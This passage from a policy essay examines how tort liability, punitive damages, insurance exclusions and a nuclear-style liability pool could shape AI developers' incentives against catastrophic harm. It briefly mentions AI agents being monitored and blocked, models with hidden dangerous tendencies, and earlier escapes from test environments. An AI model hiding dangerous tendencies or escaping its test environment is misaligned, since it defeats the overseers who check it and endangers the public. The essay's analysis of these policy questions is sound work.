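Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that no precedent exists for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that the Constitution allows few punitive awards to exceed nine times the compensation. If the injured patients received $5 million, an extra $95 million would be 19 times as much. A legislature could change the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit, though it might be able to have the money collected as a civil penalty instead.

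Under the proposal, the definition of harm matters for catastrophes because a court can make a developer pay damages for a near miss only if someone can sue over the smaller harm that occurred. The patients in the trial could sue under ordinary negligence law because they suffered physical injuries. The victim of an intrusion that caused only financial loss might need a broader statute to sue.

### Where the money and staff go

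A developer that expects to pay for its mistakes will concentrate on the mistakes that cost it most. Suppose a team of engineers could either reduce what the developer pays for bad tax advice by $60 million a year or reduce the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The second project is worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the developer. Under a broad duty, the team would therefore work on tax advice, though it would work on the catastrophe if the law did not make the developer pay for bad tax advice.

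In the long run, the developer would probably hire a second team if both projects were worth more than they cost. But specialists in securing agents are scarce, and an executive preparing for a trial has less time to review a dangerous release. A broad duty is most likely to divert managers and those engineers whose skills suit either problem. It is less likely to divert biologists, who could do little to improve a model's tax advice.

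Everyday claims could also make a developer less cautious if they became large enough in total to threaten its survival. Every $10 billion it paid out would reduce its financial incentive to buy the precaution against catastrophe by $10 million. Ramakrishnan describes a worse possibility, a "gamble for resurrection", in which a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may race to build a more profitable model because it would have little more to lose from a second disaster. His example starts with one enormous harm, but a very large number of smaller claims could have the same effect.

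### Uncertain standards

Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in a 1986 article that companies may respond to a vague duty by doing too much or too little, depending on how uncertain the standard is. A developer gains from extra care if that care greatly improves its chances in court, but it may decide to save the money if verdicts hardly depend on care.

The table compares three levels of spending on safeguards, in millions of dollars a year. Juries respond strongly to the developer's care in the first case and barely notice it in the second. The developer's total cost is its spending plus the expected harm multiplied by its chance of losing in court.

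| Spending | Expected harm | Chance of losing, responsive juries | Developer's total cost | Chance of losing, unresponsive juries | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 90% | 64 | 30% | 28 |
| 20 | 40 | 40% | 36 | 28% | 31 |
| 30 | 35 | 5% | 32 | 25% | 39 |

Under the Hand formula, the developer should spend $20 million, because the next $10 million would prevent only $5 million of harm. It spends $30 million if juries respond to extra care, since that makes it less likely to be found liable, but only $10 million if they don't. Critics who predict that a vague duty will always make companies too cautious are therefore assuming that juries can recognize care reasonably well.

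Too much caution about everyday harm might help prevent catastrophes if it led the developer to spend more on monitoring or on testing its agents. It would hinder prevention if the developer withdrew tools that other people use to protect themselves, such as a model that helps a hospital find its own security weaknesses. The developer doesn't receive the hospital's benefit but may have to pay if a criminal uses the model in an attack, so blocking all security work could seem cheaper. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges could limit this problem by dismissing weak claims early, as they do in other negligence cases. Judges would then have to recognize useful but dangerous abilities before a jury heard about the injury.

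Under a narrow duty, as under a broad one, a company might withdraw a useful biology model because it is unsure which precautions against a pandemic a court would consider reasonable.

### Judging disasters that have not happened

Courts are better at judging familiar accidents than rare ones. In a case about a chatbot user's death, a jury can read the conversations, compare the safeguards on similar products and hear how many other users came to harm. Nobody can offer comparable evidence about an engineered pandemic. Even so, general tort law already covers very large losses. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, examines how that law applies to developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help other people cause it.

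Lawyers disagree about whether negligence law can apply to the most important decision, whether to release a model at all. Weil draws an analogy to car accidents, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. He argues that a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have held that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He doubts that jurors would excuse a developer for releasing a dangerous model just because it could not have made the model safer. His answer is convincing for a model with an obvious danger, but weaker where the danger is a small chance of something that has never happened.

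Claimants may also lack independent expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan notes that several employees of METR, an independent group that tests models, used to work for leading developers, and he supposes that many such experts still own shares in those companies. Outside testers also depend on developers for access to their models. A broad duty would bring more cases but would not increase the number of independent experts.

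These difficulties have led to different views of what liability is for. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) considered its role before and after regulation. According to Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, they saw it mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived, whereas he wanted to rely on it more than on anything else. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in a newspaper article that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but by 2026 he considered advance regulation urgent, with officials or independent experts checking how developers investigate and reduce risks.

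A survey suggests that experts have little confidence in any legal tool for preventing AI catastrophes. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts about 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The experts thought incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions lowest. Their preference for disclosure is a problem for supporters of a broad duty, because liability can discourage disclosure. But the experts answered in January and February 2025, before the Hugging Face intrusion, and may now think differently about compulsory measures.

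### How insurers have treated AI

Insurance could make up for a developer's lack of assets, but nobody could sell a policy covering the $1 trillion catastrophe, because a claim that large would consume most of the capital of all American property and casualty insurers. If an insurer could sell the policy and charged the full expected cost, reducing the catastrophe's yearly chance from 0.5 to 0.4 percent would cut the premium from $5 billion to $4 billion. The developer would then pay $200 million for that reduction to save $1 billion.

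Insurers have been moving away from AI risk at every scale. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. In April, *Silent alarm*, from Insurance News (2026), reported that insurers were "moving to shut down AI exposures". Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, wrote that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November, and warned insurance brokers that most of their clients had not checked.

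Older policies often did not mention AI, which left businesses to argue that ordinary cover applied. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* discusses how new AI exclusions are fragmenting that cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what they exclude. If a bakery used a chatbot to write an advertisement that libeled a competitor, the insurer might say the claim arose from AI, while the bakery would call it an ordinary advertising claim.

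Insurers are cautious partly because many AI losses can occur at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of a full claim in a given year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If all the customers use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer faces a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion at once. The average cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive a $10 billion loss. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) therefore argues that liability without fault makes sense only where someone can reduce or insure the remaining risk. He argues that it does not make sense for AI financial advice, for example, because a market fall would hurt many clients at once.

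Insurers' retreat from AI affects small and large companies differently. A small business without insurance may be unable to compensate the people its AI agent harms, and those people may then seek compensation from the developer. A large developer without insurance must pay from its own assets, which gives it more reason to be careful about losses it can afford. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries more about the effect on businesses that want to use AI, and proposes four policies to help build an insurance market.

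Whether insurance makes companies safer depends on whether the insurer can check their precautions. In Shavell's analysis, an insurer that can check will charge careful customers less, but one that cannot will relieve customers of the cost of carelessness. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, applies the same distinction to compulsory insurance laws. Some start-ups are trying to make checking easier. Harbor, for example, plans to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring could work well for unauthorized payments, but an insurer would find it much harder to check whether a developer's newest model had a hidden dangerous tendency.

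### What the nuclear industry's bargain suggests

Reactor operators in effect insure one another through the Price-Anderson Act's shared pool. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. No accident has yet required those contributions. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

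Every nuclear reactor operator may have to pay for another's mistake, so each has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. After Three Mile Island, operators also founded an institute that sends industry experts to inspect one another's plants. Leading AI developers could form a similar liability pool, which might make them less tolerant of a reckless rival. But the pool would have only a handful of members, so each would have to contribute far more than a reactor operator does.

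The nuclear limit would be much too low to correct the incentives in the $1 trillion example. If the law capped the developer's liability at $16 billion, the precaution would save it 0.001 × $16 billion = $16 million, less than the $50 million it would save with no cap. A legislature could make the $200 million precaution worthwhile without any everyday liability by leaving liability uncapped and requiring $160 billion of insurance. If the premium accurately reflected the risk, the precaution would save the developer $160 million in premiums and $50 million in expected uninsured losses. But $160 billion is ten times the cover available for a reactor accident, and insurers that exclude chatbot errors are unlikely to provide it.

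Weil objects that capping liability makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, because a cap weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He also doubts that regulators could make up for the weaker incentive as they do for nuclear power, because engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody yet knows which rules would make the most advanced AI models safe. This uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about detailed technical rules, but inspectors could still check whether a developer had isolated its test environment or investigated earlier escapes.

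Compulsory insurance could still be useful below the level of catastrophe. Weil proposes that the required cover should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer could not train or release a model until an insurer had agreed to accept the risk. An insurer might refuse where an optimistic developer would go ahead. But the requirement would also shut out some companies that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case, a drawback that Shavell identifies in rules of this kind. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring little or no cover for models that had shown no dangerous capabilities in independent tests.
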